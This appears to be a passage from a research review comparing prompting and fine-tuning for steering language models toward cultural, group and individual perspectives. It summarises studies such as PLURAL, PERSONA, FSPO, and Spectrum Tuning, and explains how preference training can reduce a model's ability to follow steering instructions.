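Fine-tuning still used more examples, but the prompt had the most relevant ones, some of them written from the same comments as the test question. When the prompt's examples were about other topics, fine-tuning did better on all three models. Selecting relevant examples therefore seems to explain much of prompting's advantage. On Qwen2.5 14B, though, prompting with only the community's name did as well as the fine-tuned model, whose prompt did not include the name. Chen and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model that also received the name or relevant examples.

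Chen and colleagues give 81 per cent as the human reference, but this does not establish a ceiling for the models. The figure appears to come from a kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement beyond chance, not accuracy. The human annotators also chose between two options, while the models had four.

### From survey answers to advice

A common objection to this work is that a model can do well on surveys by predicting polls, which is different from speaking for a group. SubPOP is open to this objection because its models are trained and tested on multiple-choice answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test the objection by training models on survey answers and then examining the advice they write.

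They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, and sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits. Language models then turned each person's answers into training data in two stages:

1. A model reads the person's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. It writes five realistic requests for advice, each with a short reply that fits the person's answers and another that goes against them.
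2. A model expands each short reply into the kind of full answer that a chatbot would give, keeping its position.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred reply advises against it. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 sets, each containing a request and two replies, but their figures for each step multiply to 410,000.

Researchers trained an adapter for each of five countries on Llama 3.1 8B. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They tested the adapters on 900 open-ended dilemmas and had GPT-5 Mini rate the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness. They compared the average ratings with each country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers.

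Compared with the unsteered model, fine-tuning reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. A prompt that also listed the country's nine GLOBE scores gave inconsistent results, even though it contained the right answers. But these prompts were weak for steering because they told the model where the user was from and that it could use this information, without asking it to answer as someone from that country would.

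With 5,000 training examples for India, data based on real respondents' survey answers cut the error by 18.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for data based on invented Indian personas.

Much of the improvement, however, was not specific to a country. The countries' GLOBE profiles differ by 0.494 points on average, but the adapters' profiles differ by only 0.089. The Indian adapter reduced the error by 0.361 points, from 1.304 to 0.943. Using another country's adapter whose profile differed from the Indian adapter's by the average 0.089 points would raise the error by at most that amount, so at least three quarters of the gain would remain. The adapters seem to have learned mostly a general shift away from the model's default outlook.

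Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, without saying which model wrote which. The estimated probability of choosing the fine-tuned model's answer over the unsteered model's was 72 per cent in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Other raters compared this survey-based model with one trained on Community Alignment, a larger dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. The estimated probability of choosing the survey-based model's answer was 62 per cent in India and 52 per cent in Brazil, where it had no clear lead.

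These ratings weaken the objection. Training on survey answers changed the advice a model wrote, and people in at least two countries rated the new advice as more typical of their society. Their preference is probably inflated, because they saw only dilemmas from the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most. Typicality is also an easy standard to meet, since a stereotype can seem typical. For example, one rater called an answer "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion.

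The raters' judgements support using survey data for training. However, the raters never compared the fine-tuned model with a prompted one, so their judgements cannot show whether a good persona prompt would have produced equally convincing advice.

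## How far can better prompts go, and does training help or harm them?

Many of the prompts that did worse than fine-tuning contained little more than the name of a country or a group. A detailed description of a person can do much better, and in one test it did as well as the best trained model. But prompting depends on the model's ability to follow the prompt, which further training can weaken or strengthen.

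### Detailed personas

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a testbed of 1,586 synthetic Americans. They drew demographic attributes from the individual records that the US Census Bureau publishes for its American Community Survey, and had GPT-4 remove inconsistent combinations (about 8.5 per cent). They then added personality traits at rates taken from psychological research, and core values and mannerisms from a hand-picked list. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended details, such as lifestyle.

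The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people around the world. After filtering, mainly for controversial topics, 3,868 questions remained. To make a preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona and then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The rewrite is labeled as the persona's preferred answer. The dataset has 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing.

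When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96 per cent of the time. This is weak support for the labels, because GPT-4 had written the rewrite for that persona. Also, since the preferred answer is always a rewrite, a model trained on these pairs could learn to favour rewrites without using the persona. Pairing one persona's rewrite with another's would prevent this.

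To compare GPT-4 with people, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 participants, four for each of 20 personas, and asked them to answer ten questions as their assigned persona. The majority view among three of the four counted as the human answer. GPT-4's agreement with people was substantial, with Cohen's kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so it seems to interpret a written persona much as people do. But the participants were also playing a role, so the comparison does not show what a real person with those attributes would prefer.

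In PERSONA Bench, a model answers a question for a persona, and a judge model that knows the persona decides whether the answer needs revising to suit that persona. Models that did not receive the persona succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time, whatever their size. Every model did best when it first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question. The summary adds no information about the person, so the gain comes from how the model uses the persona. This fits the finding by Kamruzzaman and colleagues that one to three attributes often work better than a full description.

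It is unclear whether chain of thought (reasoning step by step before answering) helped. Castricato and colleagues write that it lowered performance, often badly, but in the caption of the figure they refer to, it ranks above answering without it.

GPT-4 both wrote the preference data and judged it, so a high score may partly reflect similarity to GPT-4's own answers. The paper tests only prompting. It provides training pairs but reports no results from a model trained on them.

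### When the model has to infer the person

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that neither PERSONA nor PRISM had shown that training on its data personalises a model effectively. They built a dataset similar to PERSONA's, with 1,500 synthetic personas, and used it to compare training with prompting, but they did not train on PERSONA's own pairs.

The method trains one model, Llama 3.2 3B, for all users. The prompt contains a few of a user's earlier choices between answers, and the model learns to prefer the answer that this user would choose on a new question. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user from those choices and then answers. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answers to those of the untrained model given no information about the user.

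| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few choices | 63.2% |
| Trained model | A few choices | 82.6% |
| Trained model that first writes a description | A few choices | 90.3% |
| Prompting | The true description | 90.9% |

The trained model did much better than the untrained one when both had only the user's choices, but the untrained model matched the best trained model once it had the true description of the user. Training mainly helped the model work out who the user was, which matters when nobody has written a description. Singh and colleagues did not test a trained model with the true description, so training might have helped even with a good prompt.

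Some of the trained model's lead has little to do with personalisation. Preference training that apparently used no information about individual users reached 72.4 per cent. Some of the training answers also came from much larger models, which probably improved the small model's writing in general.

Singh and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare answers to 11 questions. Participants preferred the personalised answer to the untrained model's answer 68.2 per cent of the time, but the untrained model had no information about them. The study avoided questions about values and used topics such as travel, so it is only indirect evidence about steering to a perspective.

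The content of the description matters too. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred written "value profiles" from people's earlier judgements. The profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the information in those judgements that was useful for predicting new ones. Groups based on these profiles were also far more predictive than the same number of demographic groups. Some persona prompts may therefore fail because age, sex and race reveal little about a person's views. If so, training a model to follow the same prompts would not help much.

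### Prompting and model size

Larger models seem to benefit more from prompts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make two Gemma 2 models include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. A language model wrote a steering prompt for each concept, and the fine-tuned models learned from 72 example responses. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently.

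Prompting came first with an average of 0.894, and the best fine-tuning method came second with 0.741. Both scored about 0.71 on the model with 2 billion parameters, so the lead came entirely from the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored 1.07 and fine-tuning 0.77. Most methods that add a direction to the model's activations, as VISPA does with its helper, scored below 0.25.

Mentioning a bridge requires no knowledge of what any group believes, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurately a model represents a perspective. But the effect of model size matches other results. In STEER-BENCH, fine-tuning beat relevant examples in the prompt only on the smallest of three models, and in VITAL, prompting beat community models by the most on the more capable main models.

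Training can partly make up for a model's small size. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to tailor its answers to personas was competitive with a prompted model about 50 times as large on two of three datasets. The small model still received the persona in its prompt.

### How training can make a model ignore its prompt

Most fine-tuning tests check whether a model has moved towards its target. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model trained towards one perspective could still adopt the opposite one when told to.

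Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each dilemma offers two actions, one for each end, or pole, of the dimension. For example, one asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each pole, which made twelve copies of each model. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which the training had left out.

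In the steering test, the prompt described one pole and told the model to choose accordingly. In the recognition test, the prompt gave the same description and asked which action matched it. A question counted as a success only if the model got both poles right. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, and always choosing the same action would score zero. These are the average results for Llama 3.1:

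| | Before training | After training towards one pole | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the action for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The trained models chose the same action whichever pole the prompt requested. They also scored well below chance on recognition, which suggests that they often picked the trained action even when asked only which action matched the description. They seem to have done this more out of habit than because they no longer understood the description.

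The models' open-ended answers support that reading. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 fully expresses the requested pole and 4 is neutral. When the prompt requested the pole that training had opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The models argued less strongly for that pole but still leaned towards it, so a multiple-choice test alone would greatly exaggerate the damage.

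The last column of the table shows that the damage can be repaired. Dierking and colleagues trained the affected Llama models only on recognition questions, with no steering instructions, and steerability rose to 95 per cent while the default mostly stayed in place. They caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the gain may come from practice on a closely related task. Some of the repaired models also often gave malformed answers when writing freely, and in the worst case only 21 per cent were valid.

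A smaller experiment used Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposing majority views. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent after training towards one group, then rose to 66 per cent after training on recognition.

### Why one view takes over

Reward training makes answers more probable if they score well, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Call the training pressure $\beta$, where a higher value means a weaker penalty. If answers expressing one view earn $\Delta$ more reward than answers expressing the other, the best solution multiplies the odds of the favoured view:

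$$\text{odds after training}=\text{odds before training}\times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Suppose the two views start with even odds and their rewards differ by $\Delta = 0.5$. At $\beta=2$, the odds rise to 2.7 to 1, so the favoured view appears 73 per cent of the time. At $\beta=10$, they rise to 148 to 1, or 99.3 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows how an instruction can lose its effect. Suppose that telling the original model to take the opposing view works 95 per cent of the time, and that the reward gap still applies when the prompt contains this instruction. The table shows how often the favoured view appears.

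| Prompt | Before training | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| Instruction to take the opposing view | 5% | 12.5% | 88.7% |

With moderate pressure, the model has a clear default but still usually follows the instruction, while with strong pressure it fails to follow it about nine times in ten. Dierking and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation. The trained view became the default at every level of pressure, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent at the lowest level and fell below 25 per cent at the highest.

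The formula does not explain everything. When Llama 3.1 was trained with a reward model and answered in its own words, steerability fell as training went on, but the models under the strongest pressure ended up more steerable than those under weak pressure. The formula also assumes that the reward gap carries over to prompts with a steering instruction, but the training data contained no such prompts.

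Disagreement among the people who supply preferences does little to stop a model from favouring the majority's side unless they are almost evenly split. At the highest pressure, Llama 3.1 chose the majority's side by default on 93 per cent of questions when the simulated preferences split 75 to 25, about the same as when they were unanimous (92 per cent). With the 75 to 25 split, the reward models had learned which side usually won and scored it higher on nearly every question, so the minority's views largely disappeared. With a 55 to 45 split, the reward models barely distinguished the two sides, but Llama 3.1 still chose the majority's side by default on 70 per cent of questions.

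Something similar may have happened to the country adapters in PLURAL, which kept only about 18 per cent of the real variation between countries. The training data contained national differences, since a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from it 78 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced preference optimisation with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the adapters kept 30 per cent. The training method therefore accounts for some of the loss, but most of the variation disappeared with either method.

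### Training a model to use its prompt

Spectrum Tuning is the clearest attempt to train for the opposite effect. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of them records of one person's answers or preferences. The right prediction depends on the person, so a model cannot do well by learning one answer per question.

The answers in each training sequence come in random order. The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. Each further answer lets it narrow its predictions. A fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model has to rely on the earlier answers.

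Ordinary instruction tuning usually teaches a model to give one good answer to each request. Sorensen and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from. On tasks that require adapting to a particular source, the tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On standard tests with a single correct answer, they were more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two. Instruction tuning had harmed the ability to adapt to a particular source, but not the general ability to learn from examples.

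They suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for the prompt to override, or may rely too heavily on questions with one correct answer, but they did not test these explanations. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues support the first explanation, since training a model towards one view was enough to make instructions fail.

In one test, a model predicts a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. The table shows the model's accuracy and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the person's actual answers, calculated from the published losses.

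| Model | Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| | Typical probability | 22% | 1.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | Accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| | Typical probability | 18% | 1.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| | Typical probability | 21% | 17% | 24% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models choose the right answer almost as often as the others, but they are far too confident, giving almost no probability to the answers they do not choose. Their overconfidence matters a great deal for reproducing the spread of opinion in a group, but much less for producing one answer from a given perspective.

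Spectrum Tuning mostly restores steerability to the level of pretrained models without raising it further. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, its accuracy was about the same as theirs in ten of 15 comparisons, better in three and worse in two. The gains were clearer when the model had to match a distribution of answers from a description alone, as it does with a persona prompt. Spectrum-tuned models came closer to the target distribution than pretrained models in ten of 21 comparisons and did worse in one. They came closer than instruction-tuned models in all 21.

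The method also works on models that have already been instruction-tuned. It cut their average distance to the target distributions from 0.228 to 0.069, matching the standard version, which starts from pretrained models. As with the recognition training, the ability to adapt seems recoverable.

Spectrum-tuned models score lower than instruction-tuned models on tests of general ability, and about the same as pretrained models. They also often miss precise requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues say the goals of ordinary chat and steering might conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.
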